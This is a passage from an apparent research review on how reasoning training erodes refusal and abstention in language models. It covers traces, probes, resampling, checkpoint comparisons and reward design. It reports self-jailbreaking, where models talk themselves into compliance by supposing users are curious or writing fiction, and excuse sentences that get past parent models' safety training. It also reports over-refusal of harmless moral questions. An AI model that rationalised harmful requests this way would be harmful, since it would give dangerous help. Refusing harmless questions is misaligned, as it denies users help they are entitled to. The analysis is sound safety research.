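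The extended traces are harder to explain. They ran to as many as 10,000 tokens and were safer than the normal traces in all six models. If states become less covered as a trace gets longer, the extended traces should have been the least safe, and they also had more room for unsafe text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra length lets the model reflect on what it has written. The word "Wait" may itself make the trace safer, since R1's traces often use it just before correcting an error. The classifier may also be less reliable on such long text. It agreed with human labels on 88.2 percent of 272 responses, but those had traces of natural length. Ri and colleagues also made their four models think past the natural stopping point, and found that later thinking still rarely changed the outcome.

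A forced trace therefore solves the selection problem, since every prompt now appears at every length, but it contains text that the model would not have written, and that text can have its own effect. An empty trace is also an unfamiliar input for a model without a thinking switch, and a short, bland reply to it would count as safe. The wording of the one-sentence trace leans towards answering, yet five of the six models were still at least 94 percent safe with it, so the gain can't come from a hint about safety. Unlike a normal trace, the one-sentence trace contains no guessing about the user or planning of an answer.

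Yan and colleagues tested the content of traces more directly. They began the traces of eight models with a sentence committing the model to a careless style of reasoning, such as seeking simple confirmation of its first idea. Harmful compliance was about 10 points higher on average than when the traces began with an instruction to avoid that style. They then fine-tuned the same models on two sets of mathematics traces of similar length, which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include the careless patterns in one set and leave them out of the other. In the four conventional models, harmful compliance rose by an average of 12.9 points after the careless traces and fell by 2.9 after the others. In the four mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, it rose by 16.8 points after the careless traces and 6.4 after the others. Harmful compliance was higher after the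 careless traces in seven of the eight models, so a trace's content matters even when its length is about the same.

These training runs also help test whether general drift from the starting model explains the rise in harmful compliance. In a separate comparison, Yan and colleagues gave the models the same mathematics problems but trained them only to copy text from the input. Harmful compliance fell by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 points after training on worked reasoning. Drift could still explain this difference, because copying is easy and may barely have changed the weights. The correlation between harmful compliance and KL divergence from the starting model, measured at eight checkpoints in each of four models, is harder to reconcile with drift. If drift were the cause, the correlation should be positive in every model, but it was 0.89 in OLMo2-1B and −0.80 in Mistral-7B.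 However, eight checkpoints are few, and the divergence was measured on mathematics prompts, so it may miss changes in how the model responds to other requests.

### Restarting from the same point

Resampling is a less intrusive way to deal with selection. The researcher keeps a prompt and the beginning of a trace that the model wrote itself, then has the model continue it many times. The continuations share the same history, so they differ only because of random sampling. Repeating this with different beginnings shows how much each one determines whether the model refuses.

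Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the idea to complete traces. They used 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts and four models: two distilled R1 models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five final answers per trace. Another model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful content). The trace has no influence on the outcome if a prompt's scores vary as much after one fixed trace as they do across all its traces, and it fully determines the outcome if the scores stop varying once the trace is fixed.

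With the trace fixed, the average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS, so the scores hardly varied once the trace was complete. It fell by only about half in the distilled Llama model (from 0.212 to 0.108) and the distilled Qwen model (from 0.230 to 0.118), so the same finished trace could still lead these models to quite different answers. Some of the remaining spread may reflect how detailed the harmful answers were, but it could also come partly from failures at the last step, when the model goes from its trace to its answer.

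Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted the model after each sentence of a trace to find where the outcome was determined. They chose 32 prompts per model for which some traces led almost always to refusal and others almost always to compliance. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became more certain gradually, while in the distilled Llama model it was often settled after one sentence. For a request about identity theft, the Llama model's average score was 0.98 when the trace opened with the model trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it opened by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same two sentences gave averages of 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model, possibly because both models learned their reasoning patterns from R1.

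When the first sentence of a trace already settles that the model won't refuse, the failure doesn't depend on the trace being long. The coverage gap could still explain it, but only if the gap starts almost at the beginning of the trace. That is possible, because ordinary safety training teaches a model to open its reply with a refusal, and these traces open with "Okay". The experiment doesn't show how common such early failures are, because Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts on which the trace decided the outcome.

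Ri and colleagues used a much broader set of prompts and also found that outcomes settle early. They cut traces at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. Disagreement among the eight was already below 0.2 at the 20 percent cut, on a scale where coin flips would score 0.875. Easy prompts account for some of this agreement, because if the model always refuses or always complies with a prompt, the eight responses will match wherever the trace is cut.

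They also looked for places where the text of a trace swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They sampled 100 responses from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Most of them occurred when at least 95 percent of the responses already had the same outcome. So when a trace appears to shift from refusal to compliance, the model may have been likely to comply all along, and researchers who only read traces will tend to place the failure too late.

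Cutting traces short had a clearer effect in the distilled R1 models. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) removed more and more of the trace and forced an answer, and the models refused more often. The prompts stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the change. The result agrees with the empty-trace test and suggests that the later part of a trace reduces refusal somewhat in these models, even if the opening often determines whether they refuse.

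### Reading the signals inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations, the numbers the model computes at each token. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it to every token of the prompt and trace. In poorly protected models, including the distilled R1 models, the refusal score rose during the trace and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the trace. Models that did better on safety benchmarks, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop.

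Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse until the end and then suppress the intention. Their probe can't quite establish this. The refusals it was trained on were all responses to harmful prompts, and the ordinary answers were nearly all responses to harmless ones, so a probe that detected only harm would have scored just as well in training. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by building two probes for Qwen3-4B, one to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and the other to distinguish refusal from compliance among harmful requests alone. The harm probe worked throughout, with thinking on or off. The refusal probe worked with thinking off, but with thinking on, its scores for refusals and compliances overlapped inside the trace. The high plateau that Yin and colleagues found may therefore reflect recognition of harm more than an intention to refuse.

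In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a drop in the refusal signal at the start of the trace rather than the end. They took internal directions linked to refusal from the standard chat versions of Llama and Qwen and measured how active they were in the distilled R1 models. On harmful prompts, the signal in the R1 models fell below that in the chat models at the first generated token. Forcing that token to be "Safety" cut harmful compliance on StrongReject from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in R1-7B and from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in R1-8B.

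Like the resampling, the forced token shows that the start of the trace has a strong influence. But the gap between the models is not evidence that R1-8B lost a signal it once had, because it was trained from the base version of Llama, not the chat version. The two kinds of model also use the first token differently, since a chat model may already be starting a refusal, whereas an R1 model usually writes "Okay" or "Alright" even when it goes on to refuse.

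The same model can have both an early drop and a late drop. The signal could start low because the trace opens with a stock phrase, rise as the model discusses the harm, and fall when the trace closes. Ri and colleagues found a related pattern in their four models. A probe on the first token of the trace predicted the final outcome well, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Refusals and compliances then became harder to tell apart in the middle of the trace and easier again at the end. Yan and colleagues may have seen the two overlap because they averaged their scores over the whole trace.

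### What a late drop leaves open

If the harm signal stays strong until the last tokens of the trace and then drops, the model recognised the harm, and its training covered recognition well enough. The failure lies in the step from trace to answer, and it has two possible causes. Mathematics training, where an answer follows nearly every trace, may have taught the model to answer after the closing tokens, whatever the trace contains. Alternatively, safety training may have included no long traces followed by a refusal, so the model never learned to make that transition. Both would produce the same drop in the finished model.

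The choice of models narrows down the cause a little, since RLVR is neither necessary nor sufficient for the drop. The distilled R1 models show it without any reinforcement learning of their own, though they may have inherited it from R1. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no drop, although Yin and colleagues class them as trained with RLVR.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They fed each head's output at the closing tokens into the probe separately and found a few that pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off 3 percent of the heads reduced harmful compliance to below 10 percent. The models could refuse without new training, so they did not completely lack the ability. This result doesn't explain how the heads came to work against refusal. They could have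 learned to do so from a reward or by imitation, or they could be general machinery for starting an answer, which safety training never adjusted.

Yamaguchi and colleagues instead tried to remove refusal. Earlier research had found that erasing a single direction from a chat model's activations switches refusal off with little other damage. In the four reasoning models, erasing such a direction increased harmful compliance less reliably and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent. Refusal seems to be more closely tied to reasoning in these models. Yan and colleagues found a similar overlap when they switched off the neurons most associated with refusal. Harmful compliance rose by 13.3 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 18.2 points, whereas switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by 7.3 points. This overlap could let mathematics training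 change refusal without any harmful prompts in the data, but it is consistent with both drift and a reward that discourages declining.

The late drop in the refusal score also led to a repair that needs few training examples. Yin and colleagues ranked 40,000 safety training examples by how far the score fell at the end of the trace and fine-tuned the models on the 700 with the largest falls. On JailbreakBench, a set of plain harmful requests, harmful compliance fell from 32.0 to 5.0 percent in R1-8B and from 31.2 to 3.0 percent in R1-7B. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered it to 2.5 and 1.0 percent, respectively. Scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by about a point or less.

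The success with so few examples suggests that most of what refusal requires was already in place. But the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on 700 randomly chosen examples, so the ranking may have contributed little. The result also doesn't identify the cause, because a few hundred examples could be enough either to teach a missing transition or to override a habit of answering.

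## Finding the training stage that did the damage

To find out when a model's refusal weakened, a researcher can use the checkpoints that developers save at the end of each training stage. Comparing each checkpoint with the model that the stage started from shows how much harmful compliance the stage added.

Suppose an instruct model that has had safety training complies with 5 percent of a set of harmful prompts. After SFT on traces it complies with 60 percent, and after RLVR with 70 percent. Most of the increase happened during SFT, before the model received any reward for reasoning, so that reward can't have caused it. Possible causes include a gap in safety coverage, general drift, or a reward used to train the teacher that wrote the traces. The last 10 points could come from the RLVR reward, longer traces, or further drift.

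Log-odds are again a useful check on the percentages, because a harmful stage may barely change the refusal rate of a model that already refuses almost always or almost never.

The trained model also has to be compared with its actual parent, and published studies sometimes use another model. Yong and Bach list Nvidia's Nemotron as trained with reinforcement learning alone, but a note under their table says that Nvidia started from a distilled R1 model. Their comparison of Nemotron with a Qwen instruct model therefore covers both distillation and reinforcement learning, and the distillation may have done the damage. They give the parent of UniReason, their other example, only as "Qwen3", a name that covers both pretrained models and finished reasoning models. So neither case establishes that RLVR alone causes self-jailbreaking.

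Testing several checkpoints within a stage also helps. Ren and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base got worse at following instructions after one pass through their mathematics traces, but after eight passes it was better than before training. Someone who tested only an early checkpoint would have wrongly concluded that the stage as a whole harmed instruction following.

### Refusal lost before any reinforcement learning

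The clearest published loss of safety comes from SFT. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team had built from it, on 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. A moderation model judged 16.7 percent of the answers harmful before reasoning training and 60.4 percent after it.

Huang and colleagues describe their pipeline as a simplified version of DeepSeek's, which relied on reinforcement learning, but s1.1-32B was trained without it. Its developers fine-tuned the instruct model on about 1,000 problems with written-out traces, so rewards in its own training can't explain the rise.

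Cho and colleagues tested the same pair of models with a different prompt format and a different judge. On their sample of BeaverTails prompts, the harmful rate rose from 9.9 to 50.3 percent. The rates differ between the two studies, but in both the increase was 40 percentage points or slightly more.

SFT on traces doesn't always do this much damage. LIMO-32B, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave harmful answers to 29.5 percent of the prompts in *Safety Tax*. Huang and colleagues suggest that harm grows in proportion to the gain in reasoning, but OpenThinker-32B, another SFT model trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, does not fit that pattern. In Cho and colleagues' tests, it beat s1.1-32B on all three mathematics benchmarks, yet its harmful rate on BeaverTails was 27.5 percent, little more than half that of s1.1-32B.

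OpenThinker is also hard to explain by general drift. Its training set had about 114,000 examples, over a hundred times as many as s1.1's, so its weights should have moved further and its refusal should have suffered more. This evidence is tentative because neither study measured how far the weights moved, but it suggests that the content of the traces matters, as Yan and colleagues found when they compared careless traces with careful ones.

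Huang and colleagues also report a harmful score of 50.7 percent for R1-32B, and again treat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the parent. Jiang and colleagues' table lists a base model as the parent instead. The 34-point difference is therefore between two separate descendants of that base model, and doesn't measure what DeepSeek's distillation removed.

After finding that 1,000 reasoning examples undid much of the safety training, they tested the reverse by fine-tuning s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. With DirectRefusal, the set of short template refusals, harmful answers fell to 0.8 percent. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks also fell, from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. That is below the instruct model's 40.8 percent, so the refusals erased the gain from reasoning training.

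The weaker form of general drift, in which each stage erodes whatever it does not maintain, predicts this symmetry. But DirectRefusal attaches the same short trace to every refusal, which may directly teach a model to stop reasoning early. With SafeChain, whose traces are long, accuracy fell only to 56.3 percent and harmful answers only to 30.8 percent. In LIMO-32B, SafeChain did not improve safety (29.5 percent before and 30.5 after), which counts against the idea that the model lacked only long safety traces.

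### What SFT changed inside s1.1-7B

Yong and Bach compared a smaller model from the same series, s1.1-7B, with its parent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They identified two directions in the activations, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. For compliance, they told the parent to help with everything in some runs and decline everything in others, then took the average difference in its activations. For perceived harm, they told it to classify every request as harmful in some runs and as harmless in others. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

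On harmful prompts, the parent model's activations pointed strongly away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it. Yong and Bach measured this at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its trace. Ordinary safety training covers that state best, so if missing coverage were the only cause, we would expect little change there.

However, the compliance score may be confounded by response length. The parent usually writes a long response when it complies and a short one when it refuses. A model that has learned to open every response with a long trace could therefore score high on this direction only because it is about to write a lot.

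The trace then seems to make the model more likely to comply. In one example, a user asked for a website promoting white supremacy. Early in the trace, the model noted that this was illegal. Later, it supposed that the user was curious, writing a story or studying extremism. Over these later sentences, the signal for perceived harm fell and the signal for compliance rose.

Yong and Bach also took traces that already contained a self-jailbreaking sentence and strengthened the perceived-harm direction from that point on. Without this intervention, s1.1-7B gave a harmful outline about 90 percent of the time, and stronger interventions produced more refusals. This fits their view that the model's own reasoning lowers its perceived harm. But strengthening the direction might also produce refusals in traces where perceived harm had never dropped, and a comparison with such traces would make the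 test more convincing.

These results are consistent with the finding that reasoning models still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the prompts, the models labelled 95 to 99 percent unsafe, but they were asked straight after the prompt, before any excuses appeared. It is unclear whether SFT itself also lowers perceived harm at that point, because the answer changed substantially with the method used to extract the direction.

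Another test suggests that part of the weakness was there before reasoning training. Yong and Bach copied self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B's traces into harmful prompts, and these could get past the safety training of the parent model and of models from another family. On this evidence, SFT taught the model to write excuses that would already have worked on its parent. This is close to the coverage gap explanation, in which training led the model into states where refusal had always been weak. But the test put the excuses in the user's prompt, where "this is for a story" counts as information from the user. A closer test would put them in the parent's own partly written response.

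It isn't obvious where s1.1 learned to make excuses. Yong and Bach searched its training data for common phrases such as "maybe the user", "fiction" and "hypothetical" and found none, so the model did not simply copy them. Excuses also don't account for all the damage, since only 20 to 60 percent of the successful harmful requests involved self-jailbreaking across the models they tested.

### The same solutions with and without the trace

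SFT on worked solutions might weaken refusal because every example ends in an answer. A comparison by Ren and colleagues helps to check this. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions. One training set contained the full trace followed by a step-by-step solution, and the other contained the solution alone. Every example in both sets ends in an answer, so if that were the whole cause, both sets should weaken refusal by a similar amount.

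Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base on each of two datasets, one containing solutions with reasoning traces and the other containing the solutions alone. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose substantially in all three models after training with traces, and much less after training on the solutions alone.

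The study also used simple text rules to count self-rationalization, meaning passages where the model justifies helping, for example by deciding that the purpose is educational. It appeared in 67.3 percent of responses after training with traces, 31.0 percent after training without them and 6.3 percent of the base model's responses. Across the checkpoints of the run with traces, it rose and fell closely with harmful compliance (a correlation of 0.979). The run without traces showed no such relationship.

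Ren and colleagues conclude that the way of working shown in the traces causes the loss of safety. The comparison supports this, but the two training sets also differ in other ways. Examples with traces could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so the model trained on them saw far more text and its weights probably moved further. Drift could therefore also explain the loss. Longer traces also make it more likely that a text rule will flag a rationalization. Harmful compliance and rationalization could be correlated because both grow with training, without one causing the other.

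Neither explanation, in its strict form, fits the three starting models. All were pretrained models with no separate safety training, so there was no such training to have a gap and no reward that could have trained refusal away. They still often answered harmful requests with a short refusal, which they had presumably picked up from pretraining text.

Looser versions of both explanations do fit. The pretraining text may contain many refusals that come straight after a request and hardly any that follow a long trace, which would leave the same kind of coverage gap. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learns persistence from the traces, which show it how to look for alternatives, find a workable path and get past obstacles. It then treats its own refusal of a harmful request as one more obstacle. This resembles trained-away refusal, but with imitation in place of a reward.

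A reward could still be involved indirectly, because Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which wrote the traces, partly with reinforcement learning. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning copies of one model on traces from teachers trained with different rewards, while keeping the problems and trace lengths the same.

### Safety after RLVR alone

If SFT on traces is enough to cause the failure, RLVR might add nothing. Cho and colleagues tested this with six models trained with RLVR without SFT on traces first. They trained three themselves, took three from other teams, and compared all six with the two SFT models, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B. Averaged over five sets of harmful prompts, the harmful rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 points after SFT.

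They read this as support for their theory that RLVR can leave safety unchanged. But the models behind that average differ widely. The table gives the percentage of responses that the HarmBench classifier judged harmful on the largest of their five sets, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Parent | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
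| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

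The harmful rate rose in four of the six RLVR runs, by an average of 2.8 points. It fell only in the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to most of the prompts and so had less refusal to lose than the other models. When all six runs are pooled, the large falls in those two outweigh the rises in the other four.

Even those falls may not mean more refusals. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful. In the REINFORCE++ run, the harmful rate fell by 24.6 points, but a second measure, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The model may have been giving less usable answers to the same requests.

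Of the four rises, only the one in the 32-billion-parameter instruct model is clearly larger than chance. It was 5.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, and the second scorer's result also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four prompt sets, this model's results changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction, but none of those sets has more than 178 prompts.

Starting from the same parent model, RLVR raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.5, compared with 1.2 for OpenThinker's SFT and 2.2 for s1.1's SFT. So RLVR did some damage to the model that refused most to begin with, but far less than SFT did.

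The paper's statistical test could easily miss such a pattern. It was one-sided and tested only for an increase in harm across the pooled models. The p-values for RLVR were 0.971 and 1.000, so the pooled data gave no sign of an increase. This doesn't mean that safety stayed the same, because a pooled test can't detect a rise in some models that a fall in others cancels out.

A more serious limit is that the RLVR runs on instruct models were very light. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 95.5 to 95.6 percent on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and from 81.6 to 82.2 percent on the harder MATH500. The smaller instruct model lost a point on each after RLVR on mathematics. For comparison, s1.1-32B reached 91.6 percent on MATH500. Training that hardly changes a model's abilities might also have little effect on its refusals, whatever the reward.

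The training problems may have been too easy to change the models much. Cho and colleagues name GSM8K as the training set in their main text, but an appendix table lists MATH. If a model gets 95.5 percent of GSM8K problems right, and all the problems are equally hard for it, about 69 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain no mistakes, and it will learn nothing from those groups. Early stopping and a KL penalty further limited how much the models changed. The penalty was ten times as strong for the 32-billion-parameter model as for the smaller ones, yet that model showed the clearest rise in harm.

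The SFT models had changed much more than the RLVR models and had learned to write long traces, so the contrast between them doesn't show that RLVR is safe or that SFT is inherently dangerous. If the RLVR models kept to short traces, a lack of safety training on long ones would produce the same contrast. All six runs also rewarded mathematics or code, so they provide little evidence about other tasks, such as search.

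### An audit with mixed results on refusal

A later study seems to contradict these results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compares reasoning models made by SFT, GRPO and distillation with instruct models that it describes as matched baselines. In one test, each model was asked to continue 1,200 offensive opening lines, and its responses were scored for toxicity from 0 to 100. With a neutral system prompt, the average score was 17.7 for the instruct models, 41.9 after SFT, 31.4 after GRPO and 20.3 after distillation.

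GRPO looks the most damaging when each reasoning model is compared with its own baseline. In the results that Kini and colleagues list for individual models, toxicity rises by 18.0 points after SFT, 21.7 after GRPO and 0.3 after distillation. The figures above rank SFT first and GRPO second, but their baseline of 17.7 averages all five instruct models, and each training method used only some of those models as baselines.

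That ranking isn't reliable either, because the baselines for the GRPO models are probably not the models they were trained from. Two of the three models in the GRPO average are versions of Qwen3-4B. Alibaba distilled the original Qwen3-4B from larger models, according to its technical report, and the instruct model used as the baseline came out later. The third is DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose scores are very close to those of R1-1.5B. The table compares these two under neutral prompts, with toxicity as a score and the other rows in percent.

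| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | R1-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyped responses | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Refusals of short moral questions | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |

The most likely reason DeepScaleR resembles R1-1.5B is that its developers started reinforcement learning from that model. If so, reinforcement learning changed toxicity by 0.3 points, not the 11.7 points that Kini and colleagues report against the instruct model. Comparing the distilled models with instruct models has the same problem as it does for R1-32B in *Safety Tax*, because DeepSeek built them from base models. Only the three SFT models, all from the s1.1 series, were trained from the instruct models they are compared with, and toxicity rose in all three.

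Toxicity and refusal of harmful requests are separate measures, though, and the study provides less evidence about refusal than its scope suggests. Kini and colleagues tested refusal only for distilled models, which had a safety score of 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for the instruct models. They did not test it for the GRPO or SFT models.

They did count refusals in two other settings. In the first, the models had to label everyday actions "wrong" or "not wrong", so a refusal was a failure to help with a harmless question. The instruct models refused 0.5 percent of the time, rising to 82.7 percent after SFT, 15.8 percent after GRPO and 32.0 percent after distillation. The second setting asked about news from after the models' training data ended, where declining to answer is often right. The instruct models declined 24.5 percent of the time, and the rate was 77.4 percent after SFT,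 16.7 percent after GRPO and 8.2 percent after distillation.

Some of the refusals on moral questions may actually be failures to produce one of the two permitted labels. The 1.5-billion-parameter s1.1 model's refusal rate on short moral questions fell from 100 percent with no examples in the prompt to zero with five, and a few examples are unlikely to have eliminated real refusals. In the GRPO group, almost all the refusals came from DeepScaleR, while the two Qwen3 models refused less than 1 percent of the time.

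Abstention fell after GRPO, as we would expect if refusal had been trained away. But it fell further in the distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning of their own. The GRPO group also declined more moral questions, though fewer unanswerable ones, so its results don't show a general drop in willingness to decline.

Kini and colleagues favour drift as the explanation. They measured KL divergence from the instruct baseline on the toxicity prompts for three 1.5-billion-parameter models. The divergence was 346 for DeepScaleR, 357 for R1-1.5B and 474 for s1.1-1.5B, and toxicity had risen most in s1.1-1.5B, by 28.4 points. This order is roughly what drift predicts, but two of the three models are probably related. The measure is also summed over every token, so a model that writes long traces will score high even if each token has changed only slightly. Kini and colleagues describe the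 analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

### Following one model through every stage

A cleaner comparison would follow a single model from its instruct version to its final form. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because it is fully open and its training stages are separate. A researcher could give the checkpoint from each stage the same harmful prompts and unanswerable questions, and have it continue the same partial traces.

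When a model continues a fixed partial trace, its refusal rate should stay level if the cause is a coverage gap and fall during RLVR if the reward trained refusal away. The same predictions apply to checkpoints from a single RLVR run, but including the earlier stages also tests for drift, which should already have lowered refusal during SFT.

R1 would be harder to study this way because its last round of reinforcement learning rewarded both reasoning and safety. Comparing the model before and after the whole round could show refusal rising even if the reasoning reward had been pushing it down. Comparing the model at the start of the round with a checkpoint from step 1,300, just before DeepSeek added the safety reward, would avoid this problem.

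## Does rewarding answers teach a model not to decline?

Comparing training stages can show when a model began to decline less often, but a new stage often changes the data, the reward and the length of the traces at once. The reward's effect is easiest to see in abstention, because rewarding answers directly discourages it.

### When declining never pays

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. Two were pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

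Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO compares each response's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, while GRPO compares it with the average for a group of responses. Declining still earns less than expected whenever the model has some chance of solving the problem, so PPO also discourages it, as in the earlier GRPO calculation.

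Shi and colleagues then tested the models on 600 word problems that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of them before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models ended at 1 percent or less. The scoring counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as declining. A response that explained in other words that a number was missing counted as an answer, so a change of wording could account for part of the fall.

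We would expect this fall if the reward trained abstention away. We can't rule out general drift as the cause, because no run used the same problems with a different reward. A gap in safety coverage would not cause the fall on its own, unless training also changed the traces that led up to the answer.

In further runs, Shi and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by, for example, deleting a necessary number or making a condition vague. On these problems, the model received a reward of 1 for declining and 0 for any answer. After training with 10 percent of the problems replaced, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. The larger pretrained model declined 81 percent and the Llama model 79 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model declined only 4 percent, and it did not decline reliably until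 30 percent of the training problems were unanswerable.

The new mixture gave the model practice on problems with missing information, which it had lacked, and also gave the full reward for declining them. Because both changed together, the contrast between 8 and 85 percent doesn't separate the push against declining from missing coverage. Adding the problems without rewarding declining wouldn't isolate coverage either, because every response to them would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. In reinforcement learning, new problems add useful coverage only if different responses to them earn different rewards.

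The mixture shows that the models learned more than to decline every problem, at least in mathematics. Suppose a model solves half of the answerable problems. If 10 percent of all problems are unanswerable, always declining gets an average reward of 0.10 per problem and always answering gets 0.45. To do better than 0.45, the model has to tell the two kinds of problem apart. If half of the problems are unanswerable, always declining gets 0.50 and always answering gets only 0.25, so a model could raise its reward by declining everything. At that ratio, the larger pretrained model's average accuracy on answerable tests fell from about 55 to 45 percent. At 10 percent, the drop was usually smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, fell from 90 to 85 percent on grade-school problems.

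What the models learned is less clear outside mathematics. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99 percent after training with the mixture and 9 percent after training without it. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But their test included no answerable factual questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well. The training labels may have encouraged some of this excess caution, since a manual check found that about 13 percent of o3-mini's modifications were faulty.

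### The same problems with a different price for declining

A comparison that keeps the problems fixed and changes only the reward is more informative. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) ran one with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Abstain-R1*. They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples, about half showing how to decline an unanswerable question, and then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of problems, about 30 percent of them unanswerable. Declining an unanswerable problem earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model also identified what was missing. On answerable problems, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0.

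Liang and colleagues varied what the model earned for declining an answerable problem. The table gives the results on their test set, in percent.

| Reward for declining an answerable question | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| −0.5 | 63.9 | 22.8 | 57.1 |
| −1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

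The penalty applied only to answerable problems, yet the model also declined fewer unanswerable ones. When the penalty rose from 0 to 1, the log-odds of declining fell by about 0.8 on both kinds of problem. So the penalty seems to have made the model less willing to decline in general, without improving its ability to tell the two kinds apart. Missing coverage can't explain the difference between the runs, because all three used the same problems.

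This is good evidence that a reward can reduce abstention on problems where declining is right. But there were only three runs, and the −0.5 penalty reduced abstention on unanswerable questions more than the −1 penalty did, so runs may differ by several points by chance. The size of the effect also depends on the rest of the training mixture. The model that got a reward of 0 for declining answerable problems, as in ordinary answer-only training, declined more than the others because its training also rewarded declining unanswerable problems.

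When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable problems out, the model declined only 4.4 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with 9.4 percent for the original instruct model and 51.9 percent for the version after SFT. If the SFT examples still included unanswerable questions, then reinforcement learning on answerable problems erased almost everything the model had learned about declining. If both stages left them out, reinforcement learning lowered an already low rate by 5 points at most.

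Coverage also worked without any reward. With more SFT on written-out solutions in place of reinforcement learning, the model declined 78.4 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 68.1 percent for the full method. It also declined more of the answerable ones (24.1 against 20.4 percent). Without any training, putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its rate of declining unanswerable questions from 9.4 to 59.2 percent. The low starting rate therefore reflected a weak tendency to abstain more than a missing ability.

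### Abstention can fall without a reward

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions left out necessary details, some rested on a false premise, and others asked about events after the model's training. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 percent across two models, R1-70B and s1.1-32B. The study compared each model with the instruct model it was trained from. Some of the safety comparisons are weaker because they use a different base model.

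Both models learned to reason from SFT alone, though, so their results cannot show whether rewards bias models towards definite answers, as Kirichenko and colleagues suggest they may.

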